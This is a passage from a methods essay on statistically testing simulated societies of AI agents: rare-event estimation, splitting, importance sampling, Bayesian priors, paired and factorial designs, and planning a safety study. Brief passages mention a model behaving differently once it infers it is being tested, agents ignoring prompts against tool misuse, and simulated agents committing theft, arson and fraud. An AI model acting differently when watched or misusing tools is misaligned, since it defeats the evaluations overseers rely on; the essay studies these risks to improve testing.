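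*Human Values Matter* (2026) repeated an experiment on agents' values with 100 residents and three runs per condition. Communities that valued benevolence grew, and the researchers concluded that their results remain robust in larger populations. But even if none of the three benevolent communities declined, three runs are so few that the true rate of decline could be as high as 63%.

A study can still show that an outcome is rare after seeing it once, but it needs more runs. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing reinforcement-learning systems, certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs without a failure or 77 runs with exactly one. The researcher must choose one of these plans before starting. If she starts with 45 runs and adds 32 more whenever she sees exactly one failure, a system with a true failure rate of 5% will pass about 14.5% of the time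 instead of 10%.

Many trials without a harmful outcome can be strong evidence that the rate is low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a result should shift belief between two possible rates. After 520 clean trials, the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate rise by a factor of about 14. Kaur concludes that a clean record can outweigh a single observed failure. But at these rates, one failure in 520 trials also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. After only ten clean trials, the factor is 1.05, which is almost no evidence. A reproduced failure still shows that the system can fail.

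### From simulated runs to deployments

A harmful outcome that occurs in 1% of runs would occur about ten times, on average, in 1,000 comparable deployments. Observing no harmful outcomes in 299 runs is still compatible with a rate of about 1%, and few researchers could afford that many runs of a complex society. To be 95% confident that the chance of any harmful outcome across 1,000 deployments is at most 5%, a researcher would need about 58,000 runs without one, or about 58 per deployment.

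The number of runs needed soon becomes impossibly large. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing such a rate by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure.

Sometimes a rule in the code can make a harmful outcome impossible, so no runs are needed to show that it is rare. If the program blocks any catch that would leave fewer than 100 tons of fish in the 200-ton lake, the remaining fish always double back to 200 tons. The agents then cannot empty the lake, whatever they say or plan. Akkil and colleagues recommend such checks for deployed agents, because an agent can ignore a prompt telling it not to misuse a tool, while the program can block the call. The guarantee covers a deployment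 only if the deployed program contains the same check.

Everything else in this calculation assumes that the simulated and deployed societies fail at the same rate. More clean runs cannot support that assumption, because they are all observations of the simulation. If the simulated rate is 0.1% and the deployed rate is 5%, a larger study will only measure the wrong rate more precisely. The rates can differ for several reasons:

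- **Length.** If a town has a 1% risk in every fifteen-day period, its risk over a year is about 21%. If trouble accumulates, the yearly risk is higher.
- **Detection.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If the researcher's method detects only half of all disasters, 299 clean runs give a bound of 2%, not 1%.
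- **Recognition.** Kaur notes that a model may behave differently once it infers that it is being tested. In that case, all the runs could be clean for a reason that does not apply in deployment.

The runs also have to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers sequences in which one failure makes another more likely. Suppose 5% of runs fail overall, but the rate is 50% just after a failure, perhaps because successive runs share the same live news. Failures then cluster, with long clean stretches between them, and 59 clean runs in a row occur 20% of the time, compared with 5% if the runs were independent. The upper bound on the failure rate after 59 clean runs rises from 5% to about 9%.

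### Starting runs close to failure

*Splitting* replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Suppose the stock of fish falls below 100 tons in 10% of runs. Of those runs, 10% go on to fall below 50 tons, and 10% of those end in collapse. The overall collapse rate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 0.1%. A researcher can estimate it in stages:

1. She runs the society 100 times and saves its complete state whenever the stock first falls below 100 tons.
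2. She starts 100 new runs from these saved states, with fresh randomness, and saves the state of each run that falls below 50 tons.
3. She starts another 100 runs from there and counts the collapses.
4. She multiplies the shares from the three stages.

If all the branches were independent, the standard error would be about half the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 3,700 complete runs for the same precision. The actual advantage over ordinary sampling is smaller because branches from the same saved state resemble each other.

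In *adaptive* splitting, the program repeatedly discards the runs that have made the least progress towards failure and replaces them with branches of the others. Climate scientists use this method to study a possible collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation. The method requires a *score function*, which measures how close each run is to failure. *Resilience of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024) explains that the estimated probability is correct on average with any suitable score, but a poor score makes the method inefficient. The ideal score is the probability of collapse from the current state, but the researcher does not know that probability.

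When transitions are sudden, a splitting estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in any single study. Suppose that in another 0.1% of runs, the agents take all the fish from a full lake in a single month, which raises the true collapse rate to 0.2%. About 90% of splitting studies with 100 first-stage runs would include no sudden collapses and would typically report half the true risk. Most of the others would include one and report roughly five times the true risk. The stock is a bad score here because it doesn't show what the agents are about to do. *SCARCE* (2026) learns a score from data because designing one by hand requires detailed knowledge of how failures happen, but examples of gradual failures may not help with a sudden one.

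Splitting leaves the simulation's code unchanged, as *On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis* (2013) notes for epidemic models, so it can in principle work with hosted language models. The difficulty is saving the full state of a run. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the conversation history, the states of the agent, its tools and the simulator, and the random seed. For splitting, the researcher has to give each branch a different seed, because a repeatable program would otherwise produce identical branches. The checkpoints for coding agents in *RippleCP* (2026) omit running processes and open tool sessions, and the program uses the transcript to rebuild what the agent can see. A branch from such a checkpoint may start in a state that the original run never reached.

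*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the output of a single model. The method periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished texts that seem more likely to end in the harmful output, based on the model's internal representations. Researchers using a hosted model normally cannot see these representations, so they would have to estimate that likelihood from messages and actions.

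### States written by hand

A researcher can skip the early stages by writing the dangerous starting states herself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses evaluations that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start an agent at each one. In a published test, two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The researchers asked how many attempts an agent could make, based on each record, with 97.5% confidence that the risk of completing the task would stay below 1%.

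If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one. It covers only ten if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. This difference matters for societies whose agents have long memories, because they may be able to continue a failed plan the next day.

Both figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that an agent in deployment is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state. The evaluation does not test this assumption. In an invented example where it fails, one town in ten has an arsonist. Two steps lead to disaster, and both always happen in towns with an arsonist and never in the others. A researcher who tests each step in freshly built towns finds a rate of 10% for each and multiplies them to get 1%, but the true rate of disaster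 is 10%. Splitting from real saved states avoids this mistake because the arsonist is still there for the second step.

### Making failure more common

*Importance sampling* changes the agents so that they fail more often, then corrects for the change. If a run has probability $P$ under the original model and $Q$ under the altered one, each failure counts with a weight of $P/Q$. The average over the altered runs gives the original failure rate:

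$$p = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{failure}} \times \frac{P}{Q}\right].$$

Suppose a collapse requires three agents each to write "thirty", and each independently does so 1% of the time. The collapse rate is then one in a million. If the researcher alters the model so that each agent writes "thirty" half the time, 12.5% of runs collapse. Weighting each collapsed run by $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or 0.000008, recovers the original rate, because 12.5% of 0.000008 is one in a million.

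The correction needs both models' probabilities for every word that affects the outcome. It also becomes unstable in long runs. If the logarithm of $P/Q$ varies independently between messages with a standard deviation of 0.1, its sum over 10,000 messages has a standard deviation of 10. A run one standard deviation above the median then has about 22,000 times the weight of the median run, so a few runs can determine the estimate.

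The altered agents may also fail in different ways from the original agents, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls under-coverage. If the researcher makes the agents greedier but the original agents' collapses mostly come from misunderstandings, she may see hundreds of collapses and still underestimate the rate. When a run does include a misunderstanding, it can have an enormous weight in the estimate.

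### Extrapolating from near misses

A third method estimates each test case's probability of failure and extrapolates from the highest probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict whether any of many user queries would elicit harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that produces a refusal may still have a small chance of producing the instructions, so knowing that chance is more informative than observing a single refusal.

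They found that the highest chances tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one query in $n$ exceeds, then roughly

$$-\log Q(n) \propto n^{-c}$$

for some positive constant $c$. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a 0.01% chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The power of ten has gone from −4 to −3, three quarters of its previous size. Another factor of three quarters gives −2.25, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a chance of about 0.6%. For 100,000 queries the forecast is about 2%.

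Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest chances in each test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 34% of forecasts were too low. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and drew test and deployment queries from the same source. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested.

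To apply this to societies, a researcher could treat each combination of personas and starting conditions as one query. She would need many runs of each combination to estimate its collapse rate, whereas Jones and colleagues could usually read a query's chance from the model's token probabilities. Or she could extrapolate from a continuous outcome, such as the lowest stock in each run, but that works only if near misses and collapses have the same cause. Thirty runs in which the stock stays between 180 and 200 tons contain no information about what agents do once they start to panic.

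The choice of curve also matters more as the outcome gets rarer. *WolfSociety* (2026), which simulates financial markets with some harmful agents, estimates the share of harmful agents at which the probability of collapse first reaches 50%. A safety limit would have to keep that probability much lower. Suppose collapse has a probability of 50% with 20% harmful agents and 10% with 15%. Extrapolating from these two points with a normal curve gives a risk of 0.01% when 5.5% of the agents are harmful. A logistic curve looks almost the same between the two points, but it gives a risk of 0.015% even with no harmful agents.

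### Warnings before a collapse

An operator might accept a poorly estimated risk of collapse if she could detect a collapse early. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. This *critical slowing down* makes successive measurements more correlated, and *Human Values Matter* uses it to judge how close its agent communities are to a transition.

The method suits gradual causes. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of transition. Changing conditions can remove a stable state, or a large random fluctuation can push the system out of a state that is still stable. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance. Tuesday's lake is close to this case because it was full until three agents happened to take thirty tons each,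 so earlier stock levels could not have shown a slower recovery.

The same paper warns against looking for signals only in systems known to have collapsed. A random decline before the collapse can resemble a warning, and similar declines in surviving systems go unnoticed. A fair test therefore includes all runs. Suppose 1% of runs collapse, and an alarm detects 90% of collapses but also goes off in 5% of the runs that don't collapse. In 1,000 runs, it would give nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms would precede a collapse. Short simulations make such signals less reliable, because a correlation estimated from twelve monthly values has a standard error of about 0.3.

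### When earlier evidence counts

Researchers usually know something about a system before they test it. A *Bayesian* analysis can include this knowledge as a *prior*, which describes how plausible each failure rate is, and then update it with the results of the runs. If the researcher considers all rates from 0% to 100% equally plausible, the prior lowers the upper bound as much as one more clean run would. After ten clean runs, the upper bound is then 24% instead of 26%.

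A stronger prior can reduce the bound much further, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that this dependence is especially severe when there are few or no failures. It recommends *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can justify and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. For example, she might state that she is 80% confident the failure rate is below 0.1%, and specify nothing else about the prior.

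Suppose she wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly 0.1%, with prior probability $\theta$, or just above 1%. After $n$ clean runs, her confidence is

$$\frac{\theta\,(0.999)^n}{\theta\,(0.999)^n + (1-\theta)\,(0.99)^n}.$$

The required number of runs changes quickly with $\theta$:

| Prior confidence that the rate is below 0.1% | Clean runs needed |
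|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 60% | 281 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

A researcher who starts out 50% confident that the harmful outcome is rare needs more than the 299 runs given by the ordinary calculation. If she starts out 95% confident, she needs no runs, because she has already assumed the conclusion.

The prior therefore needs its own evidence, such as experience with similar systems. For agent societies, this evidence could come from runs with an earlier model, but a model update can change the agents' behaviour. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to carry evidence over from an earlier version, some of which assume that the change was an improvement.

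It also describes staged deployment, in which an operator starts with limited use and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. For an agent society, evidence from real use would not depend on whether the simulation's failure rate matches the real one. The first deployments would have to start without that evidence, so the operator would need to keep them small enough that a collapse does little damage.

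## How can a small budget of runs be made to tell more?

Studies of complex societies rarely have as many runs as the power calculations require, partly because of money and partly because some runs take weeks. A researcher who cannot add runs can choose a design that uses each run in several comparisons, or one that removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

### What thirty runs cost

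Few studies publish the cost of a run. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which simulates small bands of hunter-gatherers with different moral outlooks, and *SimCity* (2025), which simulates a city's economy, estimate what their model calls cost. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026), which simulates social networks with small open models, gives the hours used on a graphics processor (GPU). Akkil and colleagues give only the duration for Emergence World.

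| Society | One run | Thirty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers, 8 agents at the start (*Why Are We Moral?*) | $38 | $1,140 |
| City economy (*SimCity*) | $45 or $180 | $1,350 or $5,400 |
| Social network, 64 to 4,096 agents (Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues) | 2 to 11 GPU-hours | 60 to 330 GPU-hours |
| Town, 10 agents (Akkil and colleagues) | 15 days | 450 days, one after another |

*SimCity* has two prices because its reported costs are inconsistent. The paper gives about $0.25 per step and about $180 for 180 steps, but 180 steps at $0.25 each would cost $45.

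Running the town 30 times in each of its five conditions would take more than six years in sequence, or 15 days in parallel. In parallel, however, the agents in every run would read the same live news and weather. Akkil and colleagues say the live feeds can be switched off, which would remove this link between the runs.

The price of a run also depends heavily on the model. The hunter-gatherer estimate assumes GPT-5-mini prices of $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday human behaviour, lists $0.20 and $1.20 for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. The same tokens would cost about $25 per run at those prices, though changing the model also changes the experimental condition. Flagship models cost much more. *FutureSim* (2026), a long test that replays world events to agents, reports a cost of about $50 per run for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its team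 used subscriptions for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 because they believed that paying by the token could cost about ten times as much.

Reporting these costs takes little work. *E2SIM* estimates them from the token counts in its logs, and the actual bills were only about 2% lower.

### Is thorough testing affordable?

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* considers the objection that few laboratories can afford the tests it calls for. It lists 13 kinds of design choice, including the model. Suppose a team tests the baseline and one alternative for each of the other 12 choices on four models. Running each of these 13 versions 30 times per model takes $13 \times 4 \times 30$, or 1,560 runs, which would cost about $59,000 at the hunter-gatherer price.

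Ye and colleagues reply that stronger claims need more testing. A study that only proposes a hypothesis needs modest checks, one that claims to explain why an outcome occurs needs more, and one meant to guide policy needs the most. They advise researchers to use their runs to test the choices most likely to have produced the result, and to list the choices they didn't test so that others can test them.

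This is a reasonable way to divide a budget, but safety decisions rely on the strongest claims, so they still need the most expensive tests. Researchers also have to guess which choices matter, and the large effect of persona layout shows how wrong those guesses can be. Designs that get more information from each run help with both problems.

### The same seeds in both conditions

Suppose a researcher compares the lake with and without discussion and uses the same seeds in both conditions. Each silent run then has a partner with the same personas, starting stock and speaking order. If one seed produces unusually greedy personas, both partners do worse, and much of the bad luck cancels when she subtracts one result from the other. With $n$ pairs, the variance of the average difference is

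$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations between runs in the two conditions and $\rho$ is the correlation between partners. Independent runs have a $\rho$ of zero. At a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of one standard deviation with 80% power takes 10 pairs, compared with 17 runs per condition without pairing.

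In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found a much larger gain in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns tax policy by trial and error. Sharma ran 22 seeds with and without a universal basic income, for each of three government objectives. The correlation between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for economic output and wealth inequality.

Under one objective, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. When the analysis paired the 44 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, a clear reduction. When it ignored the pairing, the interval from the same runs was −0.097 to 0.018, which is inconclusive because it includes zero. It would take about 20 times as many independent runs to give an interval as narrow as the paired one.

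Sharma suggests that each seed led the economy towards one of a few tax regimes, and that the basic income only adjusted policy within that regime. This explanation fits the data, in which the typical difference in economic output between paired runs was less than 15% of the variation among seeds.

Pairing runs by seed will probably help less in societies of language-model agents. Sharma's agents were reinforcement learners, and the seed controlled all the randomness. Language-model agents get different prompts in the two conditions, so they may write different sentences from the start, and the same random number then selects different words. After a few simulated months at the lake, the paired runs may share only what the seed fixes outside the text, such as the starting stock and the speaking order.

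The correlation $\rho$ that remains between paired runs is roughly the share of between-run variance that comes from those fixed features. If they account for 30% of the variance in both conditions, $\rho$ is about 0.3 and pairing reduces the number of runs needed by about 30%. If all runs start from the same state and differ only in the sampled text, $\rho$ will be close to zero once the conversations diverge. Pairing runs through shared question lists, as in Hansen and colleagues' energy economy, is more promising because the agents face the same questions whatever they have said before.

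Sharma's statement that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation $\rho$ is zero is true of the variance, but a confidence interval from a few runs also depends on how well the researcher can estimate that variance. Five pairs provide only five differences for this estimate, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, compared with 2.31 for two independent groups of five. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if $\rho$ is above about 0.3. With 22 pairs, the threshold falls to about 0.06. The researcher has to choose between the paired and unpaired analyses before seeing the results.

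### Branching from a saved state

Two runs have much more in common if they share their history as well as a seed. In a *branching* design, the researcher runs the society to a certain point, saves its state and makes copies. She applies an intervention, such as a new rule, to some copies, leaves the others alone, and lets them all continue.

*SocioVerse2* (2026), a platform for social simulations, creates branches by replaying the recorded actions up to the point where they split, without calling the model again. In one example, an eight-step run about the spread of opinions splits after step 4. One branch gets a media campaign at step 5 and the other does not, and only steps 5 to 8 need new model calls. *WhatIf* (2026), a simulator for policy questions, instead saves the exact state after every round, including each agent's prompt history, so a new run can continue from there.

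*SocioVerse2* attributes any difference between two branches to the intervention, because both have the same population, history and seed. This reasoning works for the physics simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), where restored copies develop identically unless the researcher changes something, but it fails when a language model samples new text after the branches split. Two untreated copies of the same simulation could then end differently, so comparing one treated copy with one untreated copy cannot separate the intervention's effect from chance.

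The researcher therefore needs several pairs of copies, one treated and one untreated in each, and she has to decide how many to take from each history. Let $H$ be the number of independent histories and $B$ the number of pairs branching from each. The average difference between treated and untreated copies then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{H} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{HB}.$$

Here $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the intervention's true effect among histories, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the random variance among pairs from the same history. Adding pairs from the same history shrinks only the second term. For example, a rule that reduces conflict in a peaceful town might do nothing in a violent one, and running more copies of the peaceful town would not reveal this.

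If a history costs $c_h$ and a pair of branches costs $c_b$, the total cost is $H(c_h + Bc_b)$. Multiplying the variance by the cost gives

$$\sigma_h^2 c_h + \sigma_b^2 c_b + B\,\sigma_h^2 c_b + \frac{\sigma_b^2 c_h}{B}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on $B$. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{c_h\,\sigma_b^2}{c_b\,\sigma_h^2}}.$$

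If a history costs ten times as much as a pair and the two variances are equal, the best number is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3. The table shows what a budget of 130 units buys when a history costs 10 units, a pair costs 1, and both variances are 1:

| Histories | Pairs from each | Cost | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 121 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 3 | 130 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 16 | 130 | 0.21 |
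| 1 | 120 | 130 | 1.01 |

Anything from 2 to 5 pairs per history gives a variance within about 4% of the lowest possible for the same budget. But putting the whole budget into one history makes the variance more than seven times as large. Counting those 120 pairs as independent observations would be pseudoreplication, and would make the estimate look very precise.

Branching late reduces simulation time the most, because the copies share most of the run. If a researcher saves the state of a fifteen-day town on day 10, a pair of branches takes another ten days of simulation, five days each, which is as much as the history took. With equal variances, the best design then has one pair per history.

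The measured savings from branching can be small. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* tested an airline's customer-service agent with a simulated customer. Four complete conversations per task used 715,000 tokens in total, while two complete conversations and two branches used 658,000, or 8% less. The method also chooses unusual customer replies for its branches to find more failures, so the share of branches that fail is not an estimate of the ordinary failure rate.

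Branching suits interventions that can begin partway through a run. For example, to test whether the fires in Emergence World's mixed town caused Kade's thefts, a researcher could save the town's state before the first fire, then make the arson tool unavailable in half of the copies. Branching cannot show what would have happened if the agents had used a different persona layout from the first day, because the original layout has already influenced events before the copies branch.

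### Several changes in one set of runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know how four choices affect the lake: whether the agents can talk, how long their memory is, how the prompt presents their persona, and which of two models they use. With eight runs for the baseline and eight for each change, testing one change at a time takes 40 runs.

A *factorial design* needs only 16 runs. Four choices with two options each have $2^4$, or 16, combinations, and she runs each combination once. Eight of the runs have discussion and eight do not. Each group is split evenly between the two memory settings, the two persona layouts and the two models, so these choices do not bias the comparison. The same 16 runs also give an eight-against-eight comparison for each of the other three choices.

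With eight runs on each side of a comparison, she has 80% power only for differences of about 1.5 standard deviations, the same as if she changed one thing at a time with eight runs per side. The advantage of the factorial design is that it uses every run in all four comparisons. It can also reveal an *interaction*, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. If discussion helps agents on one model but not on the other, she would miss this by changing one thing at a time from a baseline with the first model.

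Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. To find out whether discussion helps one model more than the other, the researcher compares four runs with discussion to four without for each model, then subtracts one model's difference from the other's. The standard error of the result is twice that of the overall effect of discussion, so equal precision would take four times as many runs.

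A strong interaction also makes the overall effect misleading. The persona layout that changed cooperation by about 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 changed it by about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. A factorial study of those two models would give an average effect of about 38 points, which is far from the effect in either model.

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues used a looser version of this approach at a much larger scale. Their agents posted and replied on a simulated social network and regularly answered a survey question on a divisive topic. The researchers varied seven settings, including the model, the number of agents and the shape of the network. Because these settings have 1,024 combinations, the researchers drew settings at random for each of 595 runs. Random draws give uneven groups, from 92 runs with one of the fine-tuned models to 169 with another, and they repeat some combinations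 by chance. A balanced selection of half the combinations would have needed 512 runs and probably covered more distinct combinations.

The choice of model explained only 9% of the variation in how consensus changed, but that was more than any other setting. A biased news agent in the best-connected position had no detectable effect on consensus, on how often agents changed their opinions, or on how easily a classifier recognised the text as AI-written. The researchers ran more than 30 tests, of which one or two would be expected to give false alarms at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so they used 0.001 instead. With roughly 260 runs in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

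Placing agents with similar opinions near each other changed the network's structure in the same direction for every model and population size, but other effects depended on the model. Average consensus among agents running on Qwen2.5-7B fell by 0.107 between surveys when they could not see their own survey answers, and by 0.004 when they could. For agents running on Minitaur, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict human behaviour, it fell by 0.095 either way. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues also call the visibility of survey answers a robust driver for the ordinary Llama model, although that result has a p-value of 0.014 and does not meet their own significance threshold.

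The effect of seeing survey answers may also depend on population size. The researchers measured how often agents who changed their opinion adopted the majority view:

| Agents | Effect of seeing their own answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | −2.0 percentage points | 0.36 |
| 256 | +2.4 percentage points | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | +7.5 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| 4,096 | +6.4 percentage points | 0.001 |

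Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues conclude that the effect becomes substantial only in large populations. But establishing that the effects differ requires testing the difference itself, not just finding a significant result at one size and a nonsignificant one at another. The published p-values imply a p-value of about 0.004 for the difference in effect between 64 and 4,096 agents. This is suggestive evidence that the effect depends on population size, though it does not meet the study's significance threshold.

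### Stopping early without cheating

A researcher who tests after every few runs and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5% may save runs when the first few differ sharply. But this raises the risk of a false alarm, because each test is another opportunity for one. If two conditions are identical, five equally spaced tests will produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time, and ten tests about 19%. If she keeps adding runs and testing indefinitely, she will eventually find a significant difference even though none exists.

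A *sequential design* lets a researcher stop early by requiring stronger evidence at each test. Under Pocock's rule, if she plans two tests, she uses a threshold of 2.9% for each, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%. She must fix the number of tests and their timing in advance.

If the true difference is one standard deviation, a fixed design needs about 16 runs per condition for 80% power. In a two-stage design, the researcher tests after 9 runs per condition and again after 18 if the first result is not significant. For the same difference, she uses about 14 runs per condition on average because she stops at 9 nearly half the time. She almost always stops at 9 if the difference is two standard deviations, and nearly always needs all 18 if there is no difference.

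For a question about rates, she can update the evidence after every run. Suppose she wants to know whether a lake collapses in 10% or 50% of runs. She starts with a *likelihood ratio* of 1 and changes it after each run:

- A collapse multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.1, or 5.
- A surviving lake multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.
- She stops and chooses 50% if the ratio reaches 20, or 10% if it falls to 1/20.

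Two collapses at the start give a ratio of 25, which is enough to stop. Six runs in a row in which the lake survives are also enough. If the true rate is 10%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often she checks it. The same guarantee holds in the other direction. The weakness is that the test compares only two rates, so it will still end in favor of one of them even if the lake actually collapses in 25% of runs.

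Studies that stop early tend to overestimate differences. In the two-stage design, a study can stop at 9 runs only if the observed difference exceeds about 1.03 standard deviations, so if the true difference is one standard deviation, every study that stops there overestimates it. Readers need to know the stopping rule to interpret the estimate.

Sequential designs also save money but take longer. If each town takes 15 days to run, running them all in parallel takes 15 days. A second batch would take another 15, and the provider may update or withdraw the model between batches.

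### Cheap runs first

Small societies, short runs and inexpensive models let researchers screen many choices before paying for full runs. *AgentEconomist* (2026), which turns economic ideas into simulated experiments, used about 500,000 tokens and 20 minutes for five rounds of experiments with five households. Its costs grew roughly in proportion to the number of households, so five households would cost about a twentieth as much as 100.

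For screening, a looser significance threshold than 5% makes sense because missing an important choice at this stage can do more harm than retesting an unimportant one. The researcher should then repeat the selected comparisons with new runs. If she tests twelve choices in a few runs and picks the largest difference, that difference will probably be larger than the true effect, because it came out largest partly by chance.

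Screening is unreliable when an effect depends on group size. If the pattern in the social-network study is real, a screen with 64 agents would probably have discarded a setting that matters with 1,000. Some of Flint and colleagues' populations even switched their preferred word as they grew.

A few runs with a slightly larger group are weak evidence that a result holds at larger sizes. In *Why Are We Moral?*, agents who favoured their relatives dominated in 6 of 8 runs that began with 8 agents and in 2 of 4 that began with 16. The researchers conclude that the pattern persists, but 2 out of 4 is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 93%. Doubling the starting number also barely changed the final population, which averaged 12.0 agents in the smaller runs and 12.5 in the larger ones.

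A better approach is to make population size one of the choices in a factorial design. In a 16-run study of the lake, eight runs could have 10 agents and eight could have 100. If costs grow in proportion to the number of agents, this takes 55% of the budget for 16 large runs. Both sets of runs contain the same combinations of the other three choices, so the researcher can see whether each effect has roughly the same size and direction in both. With eight runs per population size, she could detect only large differences in an effect between the two sets, but a screen that used only small populations could not detect any.

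## What would a study have to plan and report to support a safety claim?

A researcher must know what she wants to show before she can choose an efficient design. The five towns of Emergence World are a good example to work through because Akkil and colleagues built the study as a demonstration and left many of these decisions open. The plan below keeps their town and its rules but starts from a claim.

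### One claim and one outcome

Suppose the researcher wants to test the claim that, in this town over 15 days, populations running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 collapse less often than populations running on GPT-5-mini. The published runs suggest this, since all ten Claude agents survived and all ten GPT-5-mini agents died. The claim is limited to this town, these two models and this period, so confirming it would not show which model is safer elsewhere.

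She can't repeat all five towns exactly. Requests for Grok 4.1 Fast now go to Grok 4.3, so the Grok town and the mixed town would both be new conditions.

Her primary macro-outcome is whether a town collapses. She counts a town as collapsed if fewer than half of its ten original agents are still operating at the end of the 15 days. Some cases still need a decision:

- Agents can die from lack of energy, but the town can also vote to remove them. She counts both, because the operator loses the agent either way.
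- A town can create new agents by vote. She ignores them when she counts survivors.
- A provider's outage could stop agents from recharging. She replaces any run in which more than 2% of model calls fail for technical reasons, but still publishes it.

The 2% is arbitrary, but she has to set it before the first run. Otherwise she could later dismiss an unwelcome collapse as a technical fault.

She also has to define a violation before she can test whether the Claude towns are free of them. The published crime count includes only successful punches, thefts and arson. To claim that there were no violations, she should count failed attempts as well. Deception is harder to define. Besides the 18 confirmed frauds in the Claude town, Akkil and colleagues set aside 11 deceptive actions that were part of experiments the agents had openly declared. She has to decide in advance whether to count such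 actions, because either choice is defensible.

### A pilot and the number of runs

She starts with a pilot of three runs per town, 15 in all, to check whether the program works, how many replies are unreadable and how much a run costs. Three runs are too few to estimate variance well, because if all three ended alike, the estimate would be zero.

She therefore uses the pilot only to choose between two sizes of study, by a rule that she writes down beforehand. If all three Claude towns survive and all three GPT-5-mini towns collapse, she will make 10 new runs of each. After any other result, she will make 30 of each. If GPT-5-mini towns collapsed only 25% of the time, there would be a 1.6% chance of all three collapsing in the pilot, so she would rarely run the small study when she needs the large one. The other three towns get 10 runs each in both cases, because the claim does not depend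 on them. The main study then has 50 or 90 runs, and the pilot runs do not count towards its result.

The table shows what she could say with different numbers of runs. It uses Fisher's exact test for the difference, and the last column assumes that every run of a town is free of violations.

| Runs per town | A difference in collapse between two models | An absence of violations in one town |
|---|---|---|
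| 1 | She can report what happened in each run, but not a difference between the models | Up to 95% of runs could still contain a violation |
| 4 | Significant only if one town always survives and the other always collapses. She has an 80% chance of detecting true rates of 0% and 95% | Up to 53% |
| 10 | Significant if one town never collapses and the other does so at least 5 times. She has an 80% chance of detecting true rates of 0% and 58% | Up to 26% |
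| 30 | Significant if one town never collapses and the other does so at least 6 times. She has an 80% chance of detecting true rates of 0% and 25% | Up to 9.5% |

Ten runs are enough to confirm a gap as wide as the published one, but they give much weaker support to a safety claim. Even if ten Claude runs produce no violations, a quarter of Claude towns could still contain one.

### Running the towns

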